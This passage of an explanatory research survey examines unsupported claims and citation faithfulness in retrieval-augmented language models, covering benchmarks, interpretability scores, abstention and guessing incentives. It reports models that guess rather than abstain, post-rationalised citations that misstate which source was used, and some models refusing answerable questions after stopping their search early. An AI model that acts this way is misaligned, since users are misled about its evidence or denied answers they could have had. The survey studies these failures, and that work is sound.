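In summarisation, the number of marked spans per summary also rises with the length of the article, from 0.29 for the shortest third of articles to 0.44 for the longest third. Niu and colleagues suggest that longer news articles are harder to understand, whereas the documents in the other two tasks are more structured. But their prompt set the summary's length at a quarter of the article's, up to 200 words, so longer articles tended to get longer summaries. This could explain some or all of the increase.

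The wording of an error is a better clue to its cause than its position. A model may go wrong near the end of an answer because it has used up the relevant evidence, because it is building on its own earlier sentences, or because closing sentences tend to generalise, and position alone doesn't distinguish these causes. The table compares four documents from the corpus with what models wrote, and adds a plausible explanation for each error.

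| In the document | In the answer | Plausible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 3D ultrasounds at 20 to 32 weeks, best pictures at 24 to 30 | 20 to 32 weeks for the best pictures | A nearby detail gets mixed in |
| About 500 of the most seriously injured sent to Kathmandu, most of them by road | A team airlifted 500 injured people to Kathmandu | Compression drops a qualifier |
| A couple divorced in 1968, and the woman met her ex-husband's old bandmates again at a premiere in 2006 | The couple later reconciled and attended the premiere | The model adds a plausible cause to connect two facts |
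| A restaurant offers takeout | It offers takeout and delivery | The model recalls from training that the two often go together |

These explanations are guesses, and some of the errors fit more than one. The model may have replaced "by road" with "airlifted" because the summary had to be short, or because disaster reports in the training data often mention helicopters. The ultrasound answer could come from advice in the training data rather than from a mix-up of two ranges.

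One could test this by changing the document and running the model again. If the first range in the ultrasound passage became 18 to 34 weeks and the answer changed with it, the model was taking the number from the passage. RAGTruth contains only finished answers, so its labels can't settle the question.

### Old answers, newer models

RAGTruth's answers date from 2023, and later researchers have mostly reused them to test *detectors*, programs that look for unsupported text. These tests don't show how often newer models make unsupported claims.

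*SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) combines RAGTruth with five other datasets and tests how well detectors find the marked words. It scores each detector by F1, which combines the share of flagged words that were marked with the share of marked words that were flagged, and equals 1 for a perfect match. On RAGTruth's question-answering set, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini scored 0.603, while an older Llama 2 13B model that Niu and colleagues had trained on RAGTruth scored 0.865. On Mu-SHROOM, a set of answers to general-knowledge questions, GPT-5-mini scored 0.642 and the Llama model 0.435. The Llama model's advantage on RAGTruth therefore seems to come largely from learning how that dataset was annotated.

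Across all six datasets, GPT-5-mini found at least part of 74.9% of the marked spans. Huang and Lane had GPT-5.4 sort the spans it missed, and GPT-5.4 attributed 64% of them to mistakes by the human annotators. Nobody checked those verdicts by hand, so the 64% is a rough estimate. Annotators can also miss faults. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) describes RAGTruth++, in which two independent reviewers re-annotated 408 RAGTruth samples and produced more annotations than the original had.

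*DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) offers some evidence about answers written by newer models, from one team's entry in a scientific question-answering task. The team compared GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 with its own system, which corrects citations. On an automatic score for how well the cited text supported the answer, GPT-5.5 got 0.417 and the team's system got 0.758. However, both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did better than the team's system on the task's official leaderboard.

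The team concludes that the frontier models answered mainly from what they had learned in training. That is a reasonable guess, but a low support score shows only that the claims don't match the retrieved text, which was noisy. The team would have had to change or remove that text to show that the claims came from training.

### Stored knowledge against the supplied text

Researchers have tested whether a model relies on the passage it is given or on its training by creating passages that disagree with what it learned. In the simplest version, they replace a name in a passage so that it contradicts the answer the model would otherwise give. Because only the name changes, a change in the answer must come from the passage. If the answer stays the same, the model has relied on its training.

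Huang (2026) reviews 116 works in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* and notes that whether models follow a passage that conflicts with their usual answer depends on how the conflict is written. When researchers only swapped names in a passage, models often kept to their usual answer. When researchers wrote a coherent passage for the rival answer and supplied nothing else, models readily followed it. One possible reason is that a swapped name can leave the rest of the passage pointing to the original answer.

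Stored knowledge has more influence when the input includes both a passage that agrees with the model's stored answer and one that contradicts it. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023) tested models on such pairs, and their answers often followed the passage that agreed, particularly on questions about well-known people and things. The citations in these answers may therefore be post-rationalised, meaning that they were added to support an answer the model already had.

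### Looking inside the model

Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, tried to observe this competition inside the model. Using RAGTruth's training set, they compared Llama 2 7B's internal states for answers with marked spans ("marked" answers) and answers without any ("clean" answers).

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, the *hidden state*, which passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, *attention heads* add information from earlier tokens, including those of the supplied document. A *feed-forward network* then adds to the state without using other tokens, and earlier research locates much of the model's stored knowledge in these networks.

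Sun and colleagues designed one score for each of these parts. The *external context score* measures how closely a new token resembles the text that an attention head draws on. For head $h$ in layer $l$, they take the tenth of the document's tokens with the highest attention weights, average the final hidden states of those tokens, and compare the average with the final state $x_n$ of the new token:

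$$
E_n^{l,h} = \cos\Big(\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{j \in A} x_j,\; x_n\Big).
$$

Here $A$ is the set of selected document tokens, and the cosine equals 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction.

The *parametric knowledge score* measures how much a feed-forward network changes the model's prediction. The hidden state can be decoded at any layer into probabilities $q$ for the next token. The score is the distance between these probabilities just before and just after the network in layer $l$:

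$$
P_n^{l} = \text{JSD}\big(q(x_n^{\text{before}, l}),\; q(x_n^{\text{after}, l})\big).
$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 when the network doesn't change the probabilities. If the state favoured "24" before the network and "20" after it, the score would be high. Averaging each score over all tokens gives a value for the whole answer.

Of the model's 1,024 attention heads, 1,006 had a higher average context score on clean answers than on marked ones. Feed-forward networks in the later layers had higher knowledge scores on marked answers. The heads most closely associated with faults tended to be *copying heads*, which make the tokens they attend to more likely to appear in the output.

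These are correlations, and both scores are imperfect measures of what they are named for. An unsupported phrase will usually differ in meaning from the document, so its context score may be low whatever caused the error. The knowledge score reflects any large change to the prediction, whether or not a remembered fact caused it.

### What the interventions establish

Sun and colleagues then replaced the attention scores of 32 copying heads with random noise and, separately, multiplied by ten the output of the five feed-forward networks most closely linked to faults. For comparison, they did the same to nearby heads and networks. They measured the probability the model then assigned to the words of clean answers. Changing the selected parts affected this probability significantly more than changing their neighbours.

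This is good evidence that the selected parts matter for producing supported answers. It is weaker evidence about how unsupported claims arise, because the experiment used only clean answers and didn't check what the altered model would write instead, which might have been unsupported claims or nonsense. Multiplying a network's output by ten is a drastic change, and the smaller variations in normal use may work differently.

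Their proposed remedy, AARF, tests the idea more directly. While the model writes, AARF uses the two measures to compute a risk score for each token. When the score exceeds a threshold, AARF strengthens the copying heads and weakens the selected feed-forward networks. GPT-4o rated the resulting answers somewhat more truthful than ordinary ones. This suggests that making a model rely more on the document can reduce unsupported claims, but AARF adjusts both parts at once, so the comparison doesn't show which adjustment helped.

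Sun and colleagues also checked whether the model had been attending to the wrong part of the document. For marked answers, they identified the part that received the most attention while the model wrote the faulty words, and had GPT-4o judge whether it was the relevant one. It was in 77.5% of cases. They conclude that the model usually finds the right text but loses the information later. However, they only observed the model's attention and didn't intervene on it, and a model can attend strongly to a passage without extracting what it needs.

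The two scores also only partly separate marked answers from clean ones. A detector combining them ranked a marked Llama 2 7B answer above a clean one in about 75% of pairs on RAGTruth, where guessing would give 50%. RAGAS, which only compares the answer's text with the document, reached 73%. The internal scores had a clearer advantage on a second dataset, with 79% against 71% for the best competing method.

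### When the documents disagree

Retrieved documents can contradict one another as well as the model's stored knowledge. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) found that Google searches returned conflicting evidence for about a quarter of unambiguous questions.

*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) studied which features of a web page sway a model on contentious questions. The page's relevance to the query strongly influenced models, while its stylistic features had little effect.

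*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) extended this to groups of documents. Its dataset, GroupQA, has 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether nuclear power counts as renewable, with about nine web documents each. In one experiment, Naphade recorded a model's answer without documents, then supplied up to ten documents that opposed it, either distinct documents or paraphrases of a single one. The table shows how often the answer changed and, when it did, the average number of documents needed.

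| Model | Changed by distinct documents | Changed by paraphrases | Distinct documents needed | Paraphrases needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 | 1.95 |

Distinct documents changed answers faster, but paraphrases changed more answers in the end. Naphade concludes that models treat repetition as if it were agreement among sources. The size of the gap is uncertain, because an average question has only four or five documents on each side, while a program can write as many paraphrases as needed. If the distinct documents ran out sooner, the paraphrases had more chances to change the answer. Even so, repeating an argument changed answers although it added no evidence.

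*Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Schuster and colleagues in which 13 open-weight models preferred more credible sources, but repetition could reverse that preference.

Models were less likely to change their answers when the input already contained one document on each side. In Llama-3.1-70B, paraphrases then became less persuasive faster than distinct documents did, though in smaller models paraphrases were sometimes still more persuasive. Document order had a small effect. Llama-3.1-70B was 3.5% more likely to keep its original answer if the document supporting that answer came first.

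Naphade changed the documents and observed the answers, so these results show that repetition and order have a causal effect. He did not examine which processes inside the model produce this effect.

Asking the model which document mattered isn't reliable. Naphade had Llama-3.1-70B name the document whose removal would change its decision most, then removed each document in turn to check. The model named the right one for only 26% of 200 questions.

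Citation scores would not reveal the effect of repetition either. Suppose four retrieved pages repeat a mistaken claim and a fifth correctly contradicts it. An answer that makes the same claim and cites all four pages can have perfect citation recall and precision under ALCE's rules, even if it never mentions the fifth.

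## Answers given when the evidence does not settle the question

When documents contradict one another or leave out what the user wants to know, a model can *abstain*, for example by replying "I don't know" or asking for more information. To judge whether the model should have abstained, a grader must first decide whether the evidence was enough for an answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to decide this from the question and the documents alone.

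### What counts as enough

Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, call a context, meaning the text supplied with a question, *sufficient* if the question has at least one plausible answer given that text. In their example, the question is which famous laboratory housed room 404, the supposed origin of the web's "Page Not Found" code. A passage that places the room at CERN is sufficient, while one that explains what a 404 error means is relevant but insufficient because it doesn't mention a laboratory.

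To be sufficient, the context must also rule out rival answers. "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't settle which country Ali lives in, since there is also a Paris in Texas. If the context adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, it becomes sufficient. Inconclusive or contradictory context counts as insufficient.

Unlike an entailment test, this definition doesn't require an answer to compare with the text, so a system can apply it before the model answers. As in the "according to" test, the text doesn't have to be true.

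Joren and colleagues tested automatic graders against human labels of whether a context is enough to answer a question. The labels covered 115 pairs of questions and contexts, many of them difficult because the context mentions a name from the question without answering it. Gemini 1.5 Pro, with one worked example in its prompt, matched the human labels on 93% of the pairs. Searching the context for the known correct answer matched them on 81%, but a system in normal use doesn't have that answer.

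### Answers with and without enough evidence

Five models then answered the 115 questions, of which 63 had sufficient context and 52 did not. All five models date from 2024, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest.

| Model | Sufficient: right | Abstained | Wrong | Insufficient: right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
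| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8% | 4.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% | 3.2% | 25.4% | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |

When the context was insufficient, every model declined to answer at least half the time, but Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 21 of the 52 questions wrongly. The prompt may have encouraged guessing, because it required each response to end with "The answer is:" and didn't include an option to decline.

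Joren and colleagues also ran models on three larger sets, with 1,452 questions in total, using labels from Gemini 1.5 Pro instead of human ones. When the context was insufficient, models tended to answer wrongly more often than they abstained, especially on questions that combine several facts. The strongest models answered correctly in 35% to 62% of these cases, compared with 10% to 23% on the small set, so performance without sufficient context depends heavily on the questions.

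When a model answers correctly from insufficient context, its answer is still an unsupported claim. Some of these answers are guesses with good odds, such as when the question asks which of two bands has more members. Others combine the context with memory. For example, one context lists the actresses in a film but not the television role that the question asks about, so the model must supply the role from memory. Joren and colleagues believe that knowledge from training explains most of the correct answers, though some cases are labelling errors.

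Insufficient context may also cause more wrong answers than no context. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context. However, the two figures seem to cover different questions, because the second excludes those for which retrieval succeeded, so some of the increase may come from harder questions.

A system that refuses to answer whenever the context is insufficient loses the answers it would have gotten right. Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's estimate of its chance of being right, and had the system abstain when the combined score was low. Among the questions the system answered, this raised the share of correct answers by 2% to 10%.

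Further training worked less well. The researchers trained Mistral 7B on 2,000 questions, replacing the answer with "I don't know" for 400 that had insufficient context. On Musique, one of the larger question sets, the model's abstentions fell from 11.8% to 2.2% and its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. This may be because too few answers were replaced. If the training questions resembled the test questions, about 1,100 of them had insufficient context, so roughly 700 taught the model to answer anyway.

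### Abstention in newer models

Many newer models abstain reliably when the task offers that option. *EarthRecord* (2026) has agents use satellite images and other tools to answer questions about how land has changed, and it accepts "insufficient evidence" as an answer to any question. The models attempted 12 questions that the evidence could not settle, three times each. Ten models abstained in at least 30 of their 36 runs, but Kimi K2.5 abstained in 20 and Gemini 3 Flash in only 5.

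Three recent OpenAI models made the opposite mistake of abstaining when the question was answerable. On answerable questions that the benchmark classifies as recognition, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra abstained in 29.7%, 38.8% and 42.9% of runs, respectively. They typically abstained after two or three tool calls, mostly without viewing an image, but made a median of five to ten calls when they answered. GPT-6 Astra declined 25 of these questions in all three attempts, yet Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of the 25 correctly every time. In such cases, a model may answer "insufficient evidence" only because it stopped looking too soon.

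The form in which a model receives its evidence also affects how often it abstains. *Cartridges++* (2026) tests a way of compressing documents into a compact memory, called a Cartridge. The test paired each memory with questions about unrelated documents, and the prompt didn't mention abstention. Models abstained on at most 10% of the questions with Cartridges, compared with 36% to 98% with the full text, no text or either of two other compression methods.

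Misleading evidence is harder to handle than missing evidence. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested small models by replacing the correct answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one and mixing that passage with four others that contained no answer. According to *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), telling models to abstain worked well when evidence was missing but not when it was misleading. The test counts only abstention as correct, but under Joren and colleagues' definition the altered passage would usually be sufficient, and an answer taken from it would be supported but false. A model would need other knowledge or another source to detect the change.

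A single label also doesn't fit questions with several parts. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* uses questions that the evidence only partly covers, so a model has to answer some parts and abstain on the rest.

An agent with search tools can also look for more evidence, even if the question turns out to have no answer. *MuninAI* (2026) points out that such an agent alternates between searching and answering, so there is no fixed point at which to check whether the evidence is sufficient. It instead requires the agent to quote a supporting sentence before answering.

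Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, trained models to estimate how likely they are to answer correctly from the evidence they have so far. On medical diagnosis and questions that require combining several facts, this reduced the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, by up to 60%. But a model may give high confidence to an answer it learned in training, even if the evidence doesn't support it.

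### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models guess partly because the usual tests reward guessing. The paper uses "hallucination" to mean a plausible falsehood. Three of its four authors were at OpenAI.

Suppose a model has probability $p$ of answering a question correctly. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $L$ points. The expected score for answering is

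$$
p - L(1-p).
$$

Under ordinary right-or-wrong grading, $L = 0$, so a guess earns $p$ on average. Even a guess with a 5% chance of being right is better than abstaining. With a one-point penalty, a guess at $p = 0.3$ earns $0.3 - 0.7 = -0.4$, and the model does better to abstain. In general, answering pays only if

$$
p > \frac{L}{1+L}.
$$

A tester who wants answers only above a confidence threshold $t$ should set the penalty for a wrong answer at $t/(1-t)$. This gives 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%.

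Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks. Nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, on which "I don't know" may still score lower than an answer with errors.

The results from *EarthRecord* show how much the penalty can matter. On its 41 recognition questions that need a map, the published percentages imply that GPT-6 Sol gave 88 right answers and 25 wrong ones and abstained 10 times, while GPT-6 Astra gave 50 right answers and 1 wrong one and abstained 72 times. The table applies different penalties to these counts.

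| Penalty for a wrong answer | Threshold for answering | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88 | 50 |
| 1 | 50% | 63 | 49 |
| 3 | 75% | 13 | 47 |
| 9 | 90% | −137 | 41 |

GPT-6 Sol is ahead until the penalty reaches about 1.6 points. The prompt did not include these penalties, and a different rule in it might have changed the models' answers. For this reason, Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question. They also want existing benchmarks to adopt such rules, because a few separate hallucination tests would have little influence while many other tests reward guessing.

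*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) tests whether reducing errors also reduces accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered 4,326 short factual questions. In a second condition, each model answered twice, judged whether its answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. This reduced wrong answers for all four models but also reduced right ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the change made the models worse.

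The 2025 paper also explains why models make factual errors before any such tests influence them. A model can learn regular patterns, such as spelling, but it can't infer an arbitrary fact, such as a birthday, that its training text doesn't contain. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues show that the error rate on such facts should be at least about the share that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a model that has had only its initial training should get at least 20% wrong. This bound assumes that the model's probabilities roughly match the frequencies in its training data, and later training can change how well they match.

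### What the incentive argument leaves out

The calculation shows what a test-taker should do to maximise its score, but it doesn't prove that models guess because of benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues say, plausibly, that developers use test scores to choose data, model designs and training methods. But the four-model test used finished models, so it can't show how much benchmark scores had shaped their behaviour. *EarthRecord* fits the benchmark explanation less neatly, because it marks abstentions on answerable questions as wrong and GPT-6 Astra still abstained often.

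The argument is also about whether an answer is true, while a citation check tests whether the cited source supports it. Suppose a model is 95% sure of a fact from its training, and the supplied documents don't mention it. Even with a nine-point penalty for errors, the model should answer. A grader who wants answers based on the documents also has to check that the documents support them, or the scoring will reward correct answers from memory.

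Incentives to guess also do not explain most errors made with sufficient evidence. In the 115-question test, GPT-4o answered 12.7% of questions wrongly although the context was sufficient. It may have misread a passage or combined facts incorrectly. Credit for abstaining would help only if the model could detect that its answer was doubtful.

Kalai and colleagues note that search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when a search fails. But if a search would settle the question, the same grading favours searching. A guess with an even chance of being right earns half a point on average, while looking up the answer earns almost a full point. The incentive to guess therefore doesn't explain why a model would skip the search, unless searching has some drawback.

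### Replaying an unsupported claim

Bronder studied this behaviour in the preprint *Why Didn't It Check?* (27 August 2026). Bronder is an independent researcher. The code and raw records are in a private repository, so outsiders can't yet check the results against them.

Each task shows a table of five candidates and asks whether exactly one qualifies. In one version, a candidate qualifies only if every required field is "YES". One field that could change the result is marked "NOT_SUPPLIED", which the prompt defines as unknown, not false. The prompt also gives the field's exact location and allows the model one tool call to look it up. The model must finish by naming an established candidate or reporting that none is established.

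Bronder's program identifies unsupported claims by trying every permitted value for the missing field. If the correct answer depends on that value, a model that names a candidate without the evidence has made an unsupported claim. The program doesn't use the hidden value, so it can flag a claim without checking whether the claim is right.

Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, gave 512 first responses, two to each of 256 prompts. It called the tool in 469, gave a final answer without calling it in 39, and reached the output limit in 4. It made an unsupported claim in 33 responses (6.4%). These came from 31 prompts, and for 29 of those prompts, only one of the two responses contained an unsupported claim. Whether the model made such a claim therefore depended on chance in generating the text as well as on the wording of the prompt.

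Google's Gemma 4 called the tool in all 512 first responses and made no unsupported claims. The comparison doesn't show why, because the two set-ups also differed in prompt format and tool syntax, and Gemma ran with Qwen's sampling settings rather than the ones Google recommends. Bronder also didn't test whether Gemma would skip the call when the table was already complete.

He then restored the conversation in each of Qwen's 33 failures and continued it three times with different tool replies. The replies were the same length and differed in a single character, a code the prompt had already explained.

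| Tool reply | Result in the 33 cases |
|---|---|
| Evidence against the named candidate | The model withdrew the claim in 33 |
| Evidence for the named candidate | The model kept the claim in 33 |
| No value returned | The model withdrew the claim in 0 |

Because everything else stayed the same, the content of the reply caused the withdrawals, not the extra turn alone. Bronder also changed the codes' meanings between prompts, which rules out a habit of withdrawing whenever a particular letter appears. With only 33 cases, the true rate of withdrawal after contrary evidence could be as low as about 91% (Bronder's 95% bound).

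The model kept its claim even after a tool call failed to supply the missing value, so skipping the call wasn't the whole problem. One possible reason is that it treated unknown as no, which the prompt had forbidden. The reasoning in one recorded response included the point that the missing field could change whether a second candidate qualified, but the response excluded that candidate because the field couldn't be confirmed as "YES". This is only one example, and written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer.

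The replay is better evidence of how to reverse the claims than of why they occurred. Bronder tested only withdrawals, not whether a model that wrongly reports "not established" would name a candidate after receiving the missing evidence. The tables are artificial, and the 6.4% applies to one model under one set of conditions, so it isn't an estimate of how often deployed systems make such claims.

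In a separate experiment with 64 tasks that needed the missing value, Qwen made 21 unsupported claims, of which ten were wrong and eleven were right by luck. A roughly even split is to be expected, because Bronder designed the tasks so that a named candidate would be right for one hidden value and wrong for another. Whenever his program detected an unsupported claim, it looked up the missing value and gave it to the model. The model then corrected all ten wrong answers and kept the eleven lucky ones, which the evidence now supported. Correct answers rose from 54 to 64, and supported answers from 43 to 64.

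The experiment also included 32 tasks that had enough evidence from the start, and all the program's answers remained correct. But 30 of these tasks contained redundant evidence by design, so the experiment doesn't show how often the program would request unnecessary checks in ordinary use.

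## Correct answers with wrong or unused sources

A grader who checked only the answers in Bronder's experiment would have accepted the eleven that Qwen got right by luck. Asking for citations helps only if the citations are good. The cited passage may not contain the answer, which a reader can find out by opening it. Or the passage may support the answer even though the model didn't rely on it, in which case a reader who checks it will find nothing wrong.

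### Right answers that point to the wrong place

*CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models give correct answers but cite the wrong sources when they answer questions about long PDFs. It has 1,897 questions about 711 documents, 451 in English and 260 in Chinese, which average 40.6 pages. About half of the questions come with a single document. For the rest, the model receives several documents and must identify the relevant ones. It receives the pages as images, and for each piece of evidence it must give the page number and the coordinates of a rectangle around the paragraph, table, figure or note.

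Language models wrote the questions and located the evidence. To find out which elements a question depends on, the researchers masked each one in turn and had a model answer again. If the model failed, the element counted as *crucial*. They discarded questions that had no crucial element and those that Qwen3-VL-235B could answer without any document. Experts who reviewed 200 examples rated the evidence 4.91 out of 5 on average.

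A judge model grades the answer from 0 to 5 ($A$) and also grades how well the cited regions support it ($R$). A program then computes the share of crucial elements that a cited rectangle matches ($C$). Two rectangles match if their overlap is at least half of the total area they cover. The main score, *Strict Attributed Accuracy*, is 1 or 0 for each question:

$$
\text{SAA} = 1 \iff A \geq 4 \ \text{ and } \ (R \geq 4 \ \text{ or } \ C \geq 0.6).
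$$

Under the condition on $R$, a model gets credit for citing another passage that also supports the answer. The table shows nine of the 20 models, with the answer grade converted to a 100-point scale.

| Model | Average answer grade | Questions passing the strict score | Crucial pages cited | Crucial elements matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.1 | 76.0% | 87.9% | 66.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.5 | 65.4% | 91.8% | 45.4% |
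| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0% | 83.4% | 31.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.2 | 47.0% | 90.3% | 27.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.5 | 33.7% | 69.3% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72.3 | 22.5% | 57.8% | 11.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 74.3 | 19.1% | 44.4% | 6.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 17.5% | 49.9% | 7.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.2 | 7.5% | 31.1% | 1.0% |

Answer grades alone would put GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus about level, but their strict scores are 59.0%, 76.0% and 17.5%.

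Of the first two columns, one is an average grade and the other a share of questions, so the gap between them is not the share of right answers with wrong citations. For some models, though, the averages imply a minimum for that share. Qwen3.6-Plus averaged about 4.3 out of 5. If the judge gave whole-number grades, at least 65% of its answers must have scored 4 or 5, because a 4.3 average requires that many 5s even if every other answer scored 3. Only 17.5% of the questions passed the strict score, so the model answered correctly but cited inadequate evidence on at least 47% of questions. The same calculation gives at least 9% for GPT-5.4 and no useful minimum for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

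### Wrong evidence or a badly drawn box

Ma and colleagues sorted the failed questions by cause to check whether low strict scores came only from poorly drawn rectangles. Depending on the model, 34.8% to 51.7% of failures were right answers that cited the wrong page or element. Another 1.0% to 5.0% were right answers whose rectangle was on a crucial element but fitted it poorly. In the remaining failures, roughly 43% to 64%, the answer itself was wrong.

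They conclude that when models answer correctly but still fail, it is mostly because they cite the wrong evidence. The wrong-page cases support this well, but the wrong-element cases are less clear, because a rectangle that hardly overlaps a crucial element counts as a wrong element, whatever the reason. In one of their examples, Qwen3-VL-235B answered correctly, but some of its rectangles enclosed blank paper. It probably got the coordinates wrong, since blank paper is an unlikely choice of evidence.

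Image quality also affects the scores. When the researchers halved the number of pixels per page, Qwen3-VL-235B's strict score fell from 22.5% to 11.8%, while its answer grade fell only from 72.3 to 66.8. The Gemini models received the PDFs directly and most open models received reduced images, so some of the gap between these groups may come from the input. But GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-Plus both received full-resolution pages, so resolution doesn't explain the 41-point gap between them. The Gemini models may have had another advantage, because Gemini 3 Flash helped collect the reference evidence.

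One question is what a contractor would charge per hour in each of five optional extension years. GPT-5.4 gave all ten rates correctly and named the right table, "Contract Optional Years". But the rectangle it drew as its citation enclosed a different price table, where the first-year rate is $145 instead of $170. The model can hardly have learned one contract's rates in training, so it must have read the right table and then pointed to the wrong one. A reader who follows the citation will think the answer is wrong.

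This is probably common in the benchmark, because the researchers removed questions that Qwen3-VL-235B could answer without the documents. Stronger models may still be able to answer some of the remaining questions without them.

### A test for unused sources

The opposite case is the post-rationalised citation, which may lead to a perfectly good passage that the model did not use. For a citation to be faithful, the document must have affected what the model wrote, and Wallat and colleagues derive from this two consequences that an experimenter could check:

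- If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should change its statement or arrive at it another way, for example from a different document or from memory.
- If someone adds irrelevant material and the answer stays the same, the citation should stay the same too.

The first is hard to check from the output alone. A model that used a passage while it was there may give the same answer from memory once the passage has changed. The researchers therefore tested the second, using Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to give cited answers, and questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. The experiment had four steps:

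1. Command R+ answered a question from five retrieved Wikipedia passages and cited them.
2. The researchers took a cited statement from the answer, usually only two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin", and appended it to another document.
3. Command R+ answered the question again with the altered document in its input.
4. The researchers checked whether it now cited the altered document for that statement.

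The study treated a citation to the altered document as a sign of post-rationalisation, because a stray "Emperor penguin" at the end of a text gives no information about penguins. The model cited the altered document in 57% of cases when it had judged the document relevant but never cited it, in 55% when it had already cited the document for something else, and in 12% when the document was random.

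The figure of "up to 57% of the citations" in the paper's abstract applies to Command R+ on Natural Questions after someone has planted text in a relevant but uncited document, so it is not a share of ordinary citations. It also appears to count only cases where the original statement reappeared in the second answer, which happened 63% to 70% of the time.

The test also doesn't show whether the model got its answer from the passage it first cited. A model could take its answer from passage 1, cite that passage faithfully, and still switch to passage 4 after the planting. A model that answered from memory and then looked for the best match could cite passage 1 throughout. The 57% therefore shows how readily the model cites a passage with matching words, and the true rate of post-rationalised citations in ordinary use could be higher or lower.

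### What a control adds

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control without planted words. The model had to end every sentence with exactly one citation. From each cited sentence, they copied the four-word sequence with the most characters and appended it to a passage that the sentence didn't cite.

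Researchers asked a model who plays the Joker in the film "The Dark Knight". The model answered "Heath Ledger" and cited a passage about him. The researchers then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the passage about Ledger was still in the input.

A raw count of such cases can mislead because the model might have cited the altered passage anyway. They therefore subtract the rate at which it cites the same passage without the planted words:

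$$
\text{attributable rate} = P(\text{cites passage} \mid \text{words planted}) - P(\text{cites passage} \mid \text{no words planted}).
$$

How much this matters depends on where the researchers put the words. When they added them to a retrieved passage that the sentence didn't cite, removing the words restores the original input. The model always chose its most probable next token, so it would repeat its original answer, and the control rate is zero. When the researchers first swapped in a passage from an unrelated question, they had to measure the control rate. Across all the models, the swapped-in passage was cited in 17 of 7,625 control cases (0.2%).

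The control makes a large difference when the researchers plant the words in a passage that the answer already cites for another sentence. On Natural Questions, the model cited the passage somewhere in its answer in all 69 cases without the planted words, because the researchers had selected passages that it cited. With the planted words, it cited the passage in 58 cases (84%). The attributable rate is therefore −16 percentage points, although the 84% alone would look like widespread post-rationalisation. If only citations on the sentence that supplied the words are counted, the model cited the passage in 9 of 69 cases with the planted words and in none without them, so the attributable rate is 13%.

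The next table gives the results for the main version of the test, in which the words are in a passage that was retrieved but not cited. It also includes three search agents trained from the same model.

| Question set | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
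| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

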